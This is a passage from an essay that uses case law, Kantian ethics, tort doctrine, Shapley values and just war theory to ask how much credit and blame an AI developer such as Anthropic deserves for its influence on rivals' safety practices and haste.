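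Twenty years later, *Wise v Dunning* went the other way. A Protestant preacher in Liverpool habitually behaved at his public meetings in ways calculated to insult Roman Catholics, and fights had broken out. He argued that other people's crimes could never be the natural consequence of his words. The court disagreed and held that magistrates could bind him over, or make him promise to keep the peace. Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice, said that an act lawful in itself can be enough if its natural consequence is that others act unlawfully.

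Foreseeability doesn't explain the difference, since there had been fights before in both towns. The judges in *Beatty v Gillbanks* said that the Salvationists would have been liable if the disturbance had been the natural consequence of what they did, so by "natural" they must have meant something more than "likely".

A 1995 judgment, *Nicol and Another v Director of Public Prosecutions*, suggests what that might be. Animal welfare protesters had obstructed an angling competition. Lord Justice Simon Brown said that a violent reaction would be "wholly unreasonable" if the conduct that provoked it was lawful and didn't materially interfere with anyone's rights, and that someone who behaved lawfully in this way shouldn't be bound over. The Salvationists had interfered with nobody, whereas the preacher had set out to insult the people who then reacted. In *Redmond-Bate v Director of Public Prosecutions*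 (1999), which concerned three women preaching to a hostile crowd, Lord Justice Sedley told the police to ask "where the threat is coming from".

An AI developer resembles the marchers in several ways. It acts lawfully and doesn't want its rivals to behave badly. Winning their customers doesn't violate their rights, and releasing a good model is very different from shouting insults at them.

But the best reason for protecting the marchers doesn't apply to a developer. The Skeleton Army attacked them to stop them marching. If the court had upheld the convictions, any gang could have stopped any meeting by threatening to attack it. OpenAI doesn't shorten its tests to drive Anthropic out of business, so Anthropic can accept some responsibility for that response without giving OpenAI a veto over what it does. The Skeleton Army also endangered the marchers themselves, while a half-tested model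 could hurt people who have nothing to do with either company.

The test in the angling case also leaves room for dispute about those people. A developer may respect its rivals' rights and still infringe the public's, if building the technology at all exposes people to a danger they haven't accepted. Showing that a launch is lawful doesn't settle this, because most countries have few laws about what anyone may build. A court that refuses to convict someone hasn't decided whether they were morally right, or whether they deserve credit when a bystander hears the band and gives up drinking.

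### Must a well-meaning liar answer for bad luck?

Kant's treatment of the liar is hard to accept. Even if you lied to save your friend's life and had no way of knowing that he had left the house, Kant holds you responsible for the consequences, "however unforeseen they may have been". By the same reasoning, if founding Anthropic was wrong, the company would be to blame for the false rumour that seems to have hastened ChatGPT's release, even if nobody could have predicted it.

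One defence is that Kant was discussing law. Timmermann reads the essay as philosophy of law, and Varden (2010) uses Kant's legal theory to explain why the liar becomes responsible for what follows. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because Kant gives a similar example in his ethics. A servant obeys an order to tell a caller that the master isn't at home. The master slips away and commits a serious crime, which a guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant thinks the servant's conscience should hold the servant partly guilty.

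A Kantian can keep the rule without agreeing that the lie is wrong. Kant's main argument in the essay is that lying undermines the trust on which contracts depend, and Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically". If lying to a murderer is admirable, then by Kant's rule the liar gets credit if the friend escapes and no blame if the friend dies.

That helps the liar, but not the servant or anyone else whose small wrong has a freakish result. Hartman therefore suggests limiting the rule to results that were a foreseeable risk of the act. A reckless driver who hits a pedestrian would be to blame for the injury, because such injuries are a foreseeable risk of reckless driving. The limit fits Kant's approach, since he already matches results to the kind of act that produced them. It would probably clear Anthropic of blame for the rumour, but not for a rival's predictable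 rush after a wrongful launch.

### Does the rule go round in a circle?

Amodei defends Anthropic's place in the race partly by pointing to how rivals respond to it, so we have to consider those responses to decide whether entering was right. But under Kant's rule, we need to know whether entering was right before we can say which responses count.

Kant avoids this circle because he thinks lying is wrong whatever its results. A Kantian could say the same about building a technology that might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Then the entrant would get all the blame and none of the credit, however many safety policies its rivals copied. The entrant would reply that people accept some risks from others every day, and that the size of the risk, which depends partly on its rivals, must matter.

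The better Kantian reply is to distinguish what the entrant could expect from what happened. Suppose entering was admirable because the founders had good reason to expect that three rivals would become more careful and one would hurry. In fact, three hurried and one became more careful. By Kant's rule, the founders get credit for the careful rival and no blame for the others. The forecast settles whether entering was right, and the rule then assigns credit and blame for the outcome, so the reasoning isn't circular. In much the same way, we can say that a surgeon was right to operate even though the patient died.

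This reply helps the entrant less than its founders might hope. Entering was right only if it was worthwhile with rivals' likely haste included, so the entrant can't leave that haste out of its forecast on the grounds that having done right will excuse it. The forecast also goes out of date. Once the founders see three rivals hurrying, they have to decide again whether to stay in the race, and they can't rely on what they expected when they joined.

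### One company, many acts

Kant's rule applies to single acts, though people tend to praise or blame Anthropic as a whole. If publishing a safety policy was meritorious and launching a particular model was wrong, Anthropic can get credit for the first and blame for the second, provided they are separate acts.

Deciding where one act ends and another begins is harder. A company could divide its conduct into small steps and attribute every good result to an admirable one. Kant judges an act by its *maxim*, the principle on which the person acts, so a Kantian can reply that two steps are part of the same act if someone takes one for the sake of the other.

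This reply makes it hard for Anthropic to have the parts of its strategy judged separately. Amodei defends being at the frontier as a way to set a more effective example, so both belong to one plan. If the plan is admirable, Anthropic isn't to blame for haste that comes simply from its being ahead, though it might still be to blame for a careless launch that the plan didn't require. If the plan is wrong, Anthropic gets no credit for the precautions that OpenAI copied from it.

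That last verdict may be too severe. Suppose a debtor withholds the money they owe in order to give it to a hospital. The lender goes bankrupt, and the hospital uses the money to save ten patients. Withholding the money and giving it away were parts of one wrong plan, so by Kant's rule the debtor is responsible for the bankruptcy and gets no credit for saving the patients. Many people would still want to give the debtor some credit, because the patients would otherwise have died.

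## Can good influence be set against bad?

The debtor who bankrupted a lender and paid for ten patients' treatment probably did more good than harm. That doesn't settle whether the debtor should have withheld the money, or how much the lender may blame them for it. Arguments about Anthropic's overall effect can confuse three similar questions: whether the world faces less risk with Anthropic in it, whether Anthropic should have joined the race, and how much credit and blame it deserves. Zarkesh's judgement that Anthropic has accelerated the race mostly concerns the first question. Even if Zarkesh is wrong and Anthropic has made the world safer overall, it could still be to blame for some of what it did.

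### The driver and the pedestrian

*Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) describes a driver who rushes a passenger with a heart attack to the hospital. The driver saves the passenger's life but hits a pedestrian on the way and injures them badly. Suppose the driver was reading a text message at the time. The journey still did more good than harm, and the driver was right to make it if no ambulance could have come in time. But reading the message did nothing for the passenger, so the pedestrian can blame the driver for it however many lives the journey saved. No legal rule lets the driver deduct the passenger's benefit from the pedestrian's damages.

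If the driver was as careful as the emergency allowed, the driver may not be to blame. But Rodin argues in *Justifying Harm* that a bystander hurt in a justified rescue is still owed some apology or compensation, because the rescuer has infringed the bystander's rights.

Courts do consider benefits to other people when they decide whether someone acted reasonably, but they don't subtract those benefits from the damages for an unreasonable act. In another of Porat and Posner's examples, a passer-by tackles a robber to save a victim's wallet containing $20, and does the robber $100 of injury. If the court finds the tackle reasonable, the passer-by pays nothing. If it finds the tackle unreasonable, the passer-by pays the full $100, with no reduction for the $20 saved.

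Moral judgement is less abrupt. Most people would blame the texting driver less than one who was texting on the way to a party. The reason seems to be what the driver was trying to do, because we wouldn't blame the driver more if the passenger had died anyway. An entrant's sincere concern for safety may likewise reduce the blame for a careless launch, but that is different from subtracting the good it has done from the harm.

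### A risk of 10% and two changes to it

An invented example shows how easily the subtraction can go wrong. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without the entrant. Rivals copy one of the entrant's safety practices, which alone would multiply the risk by 0.8, to 8%. They also hurry because of the entrant, which alone would multiply the risk by 1.3, to 13%. With both changes the risk is 10% × 0.8 × 1.3, or 10.4%, so the entrant has raised it by 0.4 percentage points.

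How much the safety practice helped is less obvious, because it depends on the starting risk. The practice removes a fifth of the risk, which is 2.0 points if the risk starts at 10% but 2.6 points if it starts at 13%, the level after the haste. Likewise, haste adds 3.0 points to a risk of 10% but only 2.4 to a risk of 8%.

An entrant can therefore measure its good influence from the higher starting point and its bad influence from the lower one. It would then report removing 2.6 points of risk and adding 2.4, a net improvement of 0.2, even though it had made things worse. A hostile critic can do the opposite and blame it for a full point of extra risk.

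One way to stop both of them is to use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing up what several contributors produce together. You list every order in which the contributors could arrive, note how much each one changes the total when it arrives, and average the changes for each contributor. There are only two orders here. The practice removes 2.0 points if it comes first and 2.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is a reduction of 2.3. The haste adds 3.0 points if it comes first and 2.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is an increase of 2.7.

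| How one counts | Safety practice | Haste | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice first, then haste | −2.0 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Haste first, then practice | −2.6 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Shapley value | −2.3 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| The entrant's most flattering mixture | −2.6 | +2.4 | −0.2 |
| The critic's harshest mixture | −2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Shapley values always add up to the true total, and nobody can improve their score by choosing where to start. But the method gives every order the same weight, and there may be a moral reason to prefer one. This problem also arises in the ethics of war, where philosophers compare a war's effects with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion* (Mellow 2006) argues that this comparison needs a moral qualifier. *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka 2014) gives the example of a country that is considering a very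 destructive war for a trivial cause, and would otherwise fight a worse one for no good cause. The first war looks good by comparison, but the country can't justify it by pointing to a wrong that it would otherwise have committed itself.

If the entrant was wrong to provoke the haste, then for the same reason it can't start counting at 13%. Someone who spills oil on the stairs and then catches you as you slip has limited the damage, but hasn't done you a favour. On this view, shown in the table's first row, the entrant gets credit for the 2.0 points that the practice would have removed even without the haste. The other 0.6 points partly repair the harm the entrant caused, reducing what it has to answer for from 3.0 points to 2.4.

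If rivals would have hurried just as much without the entrant, 13% is the correct starting point, and the entrant can claim the full 2.6-point reduction with no harm to subtract. If they would have hurried half as much, the risk without the entrant would have been 11.5%, and the entrant has lowered it by 1.1 points overall. The same final risk of 10.4% can therefore be an improvement or a deterioration, depending on how much of the haste the entrant caused. The public evidence about Anthropic is too thin to tell which applies.

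These figures measure risk, not credit or blame. If most philosophers are right about praise, an entrant deserves none for a reduction in risk it never intended. And because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide, the rivals can deserve more without the entrant deserving less.

Now suppose the practice is better and multiplies the risk by 0.7. With the same haste, the risk is 9.1%, and the entrant's supporters can truthfully say that the world is safer with it. But the practice without the haste would have brought the risk down to 7%. If the entrant could have spread the practice without provoking the haste, perhaps by launching later, the favourable total doesn't excuse the 2.1 points it could have avoided. Just war theory has a separate condition for this, under which a war that does enough good to outweigh its destruction is still wrong if diplomacy would have achieved the same good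 with less destruction.

### Why the doctor pays and the gardener doesn't get paid

The law does not treat harm and benefit symmetrically, which suggests that they are not simply opposite entries in one account. In *Torts and Restitution*, Cooter and Porat (2019) compare a doctor with a gardener. The doctor omits a test that would have cost 20 and has to pay for the resulting harm to the patient, worth 100. The gardener spends 15 on a garden that adds 10 to the value of their own house and 2 to each of five neighbours' houses. The total benefit of 20 exceeds the cost, but the neighbours owe the gardener nothing.

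Like the gardener, an entrant that makes its rivals safer benefits others without being asked. If the law denies the gardener payment because people who provide unrequested benefits deserve nothing, that would count against the entrant's claim to credit. But most of the explanations legal scholars give for the rule are not about what the gardener deserves.

Some have suggested that courts can measure harms more easily than benefits. Cooter and Porat reject this, because working out how much a garden adds to a house's value is no harder, in general, than working out what an injury has cost. They find it more plausible that a right to payment for benefits would flood the courts with claims, but this can't explain cases where a few people each gain a lot. They prefer an explanation based on bargaining. If a factory needed the agreement of everyone it might harm, any one of them could block it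 by demanding a fortune, so the law lets it operate and makes it pay for the damage. If a gardener can't charge the neighbours, some will enjoy the garden for free, but others may chip in and the garden may still get built. Free riding does less damage than a veto, so there is less need for the law to correct it.

These reasons are practical and don't count against thanking the gardener. Saul Levmore's *Explaining Restitution* (1985) offers a reason that matters more here. As Porat and Posner summarise the economic logic, people who receive an unrequested benefit could often have bought it elsewhere, or the government would have supplied it. Similarly, if rivals would have done the same without the entrant, that reduces the credit it is due as well as any fee.

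Other scholars see a moral difference between harms and benefits. Porat's *Private Production of Public Goods* cites Scott Hershovitz, who finds it perfectly intelligible that the law works harder to redress the harms we do one another than to recover the benefits. It also discusses the objection that making people pay for what they never agreed to buy would infringe their autonomy. That objection doesn't reduce the entrant's credit, but it does limit what the entrant can ask for in return. People who value the benefits can still refuse to accept harm from the entrant in exchange.

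### When a benefit reduces the damages

The law sometimes sets a benefit against a harm when both come from the same wrong. The usual American rule is section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. (Its members approved a newer restatement on remedies in 2026, according to The ALI Adviser.) Under section 920, a court counts a benefit only if it goes to the same person and interest that the wrong harmed, and only "to the extent that this is equitable". For instance, suppose a surgeon who has permission only to examine a patient's ear operates on it. The operation hurts but spares the patient worse pain later, so the surgeon pays less in damages for the pain. By contrast, someone who flooded a neighbour's land couldn't deduct from the damages the money the neighbour made by selling the ice that formed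 on it.

Section 920 fits an entrant better than it fits the driver. The driver hurt one person and helped another, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would harm the same people the safety practice protects, and would harm the same interest, their survival. If haste adds to that risk and the practice reduces it by more, each person seems to be better off overall.

McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, gives a philosophical reason for counting this way. In the sense of "harm" that matters when we weigh a defensive war, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. He discusses Frances Kamm's case of an air force that bombs a weapons store. The bombing reduces local people's food supply, but also scares off criminals who would otherwise have killed them all, so it leaves them much better off. Kamm nonetheless doubts that this benefit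 makes the loss of their food proportionate to destroying the weapons.

In the version of the example where the risk falls from 10% to 9.1%, McMahan's definition suggests that the entrant's existence harms nobody. But people usually blame a company for particular decisions rather than for existing, just as the driver's passenger could be glad of the lift and still object to the texting. A launch that raises the risk from 7% to 9.1% leaves everyone worse off than if the company had waited.

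Section 920 also limits which benefits can reduce damages. If someone knocks you down and you miss a ship that later sinks, your damages stay the same. Porat and Posner explain that a benefit should count only if the wrong made it more likely in advance, and knocking people down doesn't generally save them from shipwrecks. So a rival's safety policy can be set against the haste caused by an entrant's launch only if the launch made the policy more likely, not if the policy would have spread anyway.

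Porat and Posner also warn against counting a benefit when the harm that goes with it hasn't been counted. In one American case, a prisoner murdered another, and the government sued the murderer for the cost of the funeral. The murderer replied that the government had saved far more by not having to feed and house the victim. The court refused to deduct the savings. One reason to agree is that the murderer wasn't paying for the death itself, so it would be perverse to credit the savings from it. AI companies publish their safety policies but wouldn't announce that they had shortened a test, so subtracting the recorded harm from the recorded good will tend to make them look better than they are.

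Damages are meant to put injured people back where they were, so it makes sense to consider where they ended up. But even a successful deduction doesn't amount to forgiveness. The ear surgeon pays less but still operated without permission. What people deserve affects the deduction mainly through the word "equitable". According to a case summary by the law firm Severson, California courts can refuse a reduction because the defendant acted intentionally or because the plaintiff never wanted the benefit.

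### Hurka on the goods that can justify a war

Before anyone can weigh an entrant's good effects against its bad ones, they have to decide which effects count. A company that builds powerful AI may help cure diseases, make its investors rich and give its researchers interesting work. It isn't obvious that every one of these benefits can justify putting other people in danger.

Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), argues that only some of a war's benefits can be set against its harms. Under just war theory, a war is wrong if its destruction is out of proportion to the relevant good it does. Suppose a country has a just cause, but fighting would do too much damage. The war would also end a recession and please soldiers who are bored with training. Hurka thinks these benefits, though real, can't help justify the war because they are the wrong kind of thing to kill for.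 The goods that count are those in the war's just causes, such as stopping an invasion. Once a country has such a cause, some lesser aims can count too, such as disarming the aggressor.

Hurka finds no such limit on which harms count. Causing a recession counts against a war, even though ending a recession doesn't count in its favour. Hampering science and causing the soldiers pain also count against it.

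Another part of Hurka's argument may help an entrant. Good effects count even if they are remote and depend on other people's good decisions, as when a war deters later leaders from starting another, but bad effects that depend on other people's wrongful decisions may count for less. Hurka imagines a country that defends itself against its eastern neighbour. Its western neighbour sees how useful an army can be and builds one, the next country to the west does the same, and those two eventually go to war. Hurka doubts that this distant war could take away the first country's right to defend itself.

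An entrant would like to say something close to that about a race between its rivals. But Hurka thinks that such remote harms count more heavily against an outsider that joins a conflict than against a country under attack. Nobody had attacked Anthropic's founders when they entered the race, so they were more like the outsider. Hurka also leaves open how much, if at all, another person's wrongful choice reduces our responsibility.

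### What may an AI developer count?

A limit like Hurka's could come from the reason the entrant gives for building something dangerous. Anthropic's reason is that AI will be less dangerous if Anthropic takes part. Reductions in that danger would then count in its favour, including those made through rivals' policies or laws it helped to pass. Its revenue would not count, and neither would its researchers' enjoyment, which resembles the soldiers' pleasure in finally seeing combat.

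It is harder to say whether medical discoveries count. *Proportionality and Necessity* suggests that some goods count if they follow from achieving the just cause, but not if they follow only from the means. For example, building weapons may revive an economy, but that benefit comes from the means, so it doesn't count. If Anthropic's cause is to make AI safer and building AI is its means, the drugs that its models help to discover also come from the means and are excluded. That seems too strict, since a drug that saves a million lives is a major benefit.

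McMahan gives a reason to let more benefits count. He agrees that soldiers' excitement can't offset the deaths of innocent people, but he thinks that economic gains can offset economic losses. If a war would impoverish some Americans and enrich others by much more, the gains could make the losses acceptable. On this view, whether a benefit counts, and for how much, depends mainly on how fairly harms and benefits are distributed among people. An AI developer could set new jobs against lost jobs, and lives saved by medicine against lives at risk, but not a higher share price against lives at risk.

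A defender of the entrant may object that war is the wrong model, because armies kill on purpose, whereas a developer only takes a risk, and we accept all sorts of goods as reasons for taking risks. Nobody insists that only lives saved can justify holiday flights, though a few of an airline's aircraft will crash over the decades. The objection is sound for small risks. But the airline's passengers chose to fly, and its risk to people on the ground is tiny. As the risk to people who haven't chosen it rises towards 10%, pleasure and profit look much less like reasons to impose it, and the comparison with war looks less far-fetched.

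Even goods of the right kind may need to exceed the harms by a wide margin. Many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but perhaps permissible to kill one to save a thousand. McMahan says that the good must be greater when someone harms people as a means than when the harm is a side effect. Rivals' haste is a side effect of a developer's entry, so the margin an entrant needs may be smaller. But an entrant that expected to remove 2.5 points of risk and add 2.4 would still have a very weak case for entering, especially since its estimates could easily be wrong by more than a tenth of a point.

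### Whose consent?

An entrant may still need to ask people before exposing them to a risk, even if the same people receive the benefit. Porat and Posner give a medical example in which a doctor operates without a patient's informed consent. The operation saves the patient's life but leaves her with injuries, and she would have refused it if she had known the risks. The benefit and the harm both fall on her, and most people would say that the benefit is greater, but courts disagree about whether the doctor should pay for the injuries.

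Courts are more willing to award payment to rescuers who couldn't ask first. Wonnell (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on unjust enrichment, notes that doctors can often charge for treating an unconscious patient in an emergency. The court imposes the agreement that doctor and patient would have made if they could have talked. Courts tend to refuse payment to people who help "officiously", meaning that they could have asked first but didn't. Unlike the doctor, AI companies could have asked the public, and they have had years to do so.

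A developer couldn't ask everyone on Earth for consent, and if each person had a veto, nobody could build even a power station. That is the usual reason for letting people impose risks without consent. But in Porat's account of the law, that permission often comes with a duty to compensate anyone harmed. A developer could compensate the victims of a cyberattack on a hospital, but not those of a catastrophe that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. So the argument for doing without consent is weakest for the risk that most worries Anthropic's founders and critics.

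A government could decide on its citizens' behalf, as it does with power stations. That would be better than a company deciding for them, although people in other countries would share the risk without having a vote. Citizens would also disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone with a fatal illness might accept much more risk to get a cure five years sooner, while a healthy parent of small children might accept none. The entrant says humanity will benefit overall, but the same launch could be worth the risk for only one of these two people.

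Agreeing to one part of an entrant's influence doesn't mean agreeing to the rest. People may welcome the safety practices that rivals copied and object to the launches that made those rivals hurry. The entrant can call the two inseparable only if it couldn't have provided the practices without the launches.

### Spending the credit

The most practical danger in setting good influence against bad is that a company may use the good it has done to justify new harm. Suppose the entrant in the first example decides that it has removed 2.6 percentage points of risk. It then considers a launch that would add 2.0 points, and concludes that the world will still be 0.6 points better off. But the risk is now 10.4%, and the launch would raise it to 12.4%.

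Even if the entrant really had removed 2.6 points, cancelling the launch wouldn't add them back, so that past good can't be a reason to launch. Similarly, a surgeon who has saved fifty patients has no more right than anyone else to operate drunk.

Porat and Posner find the same problem in the law. Suppose the driver can take the passenger to the hospital by a busy road or an equally fast quiet one. The passenger gains 80 either way, but the busy road imposes an expected harm of 50 on pedestrians and the quiet one imposes none. If the driver can deduct the passenger's benefit from the damages, the driver owes nothing on either road and has no reason to choose the quiet one. Similarly, if an entrant is judged only on its overall effect and its good influence is large enough, it has no reason to look for a way of spreading its practices that puts less pressure on rivals.

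Cooter and Porat describe a worse possibility. If rescuers could claim the full value of what they saved, some might endanger people in order to rescue them. An AI company can have a milder version of this incentive. The faster a field moves, the more valuable each safeguard becomes, so a company that speeds the field up also increases the apparent value of its own precautions. Zarkesh's account of how well-meaning people at Anthropic justified one compromise after another suggests that this could happen without anyone planning it.

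Refusing to count any good influence could also discourage it. Porat and Posner point out that a driver who must pay for every injury and gets nothing for saving a life may be too reluctant to drive to the hospital. Similarly, if critics gave developers no credit for practices that spread, fewer companies might share them.

A good record can also be a legitimate reason to trust a company. If Anthropic's past launches had safeguards that worked, people may reasonably expect its next launch to be safer than one from a company without such a record. But the record is evidence about how much risk the next launch will add, so the estimate of that risk should already include it. A company that lowers its estimate because of its record, and then uses the same record to offset the remaining risk, has counted the record twice.
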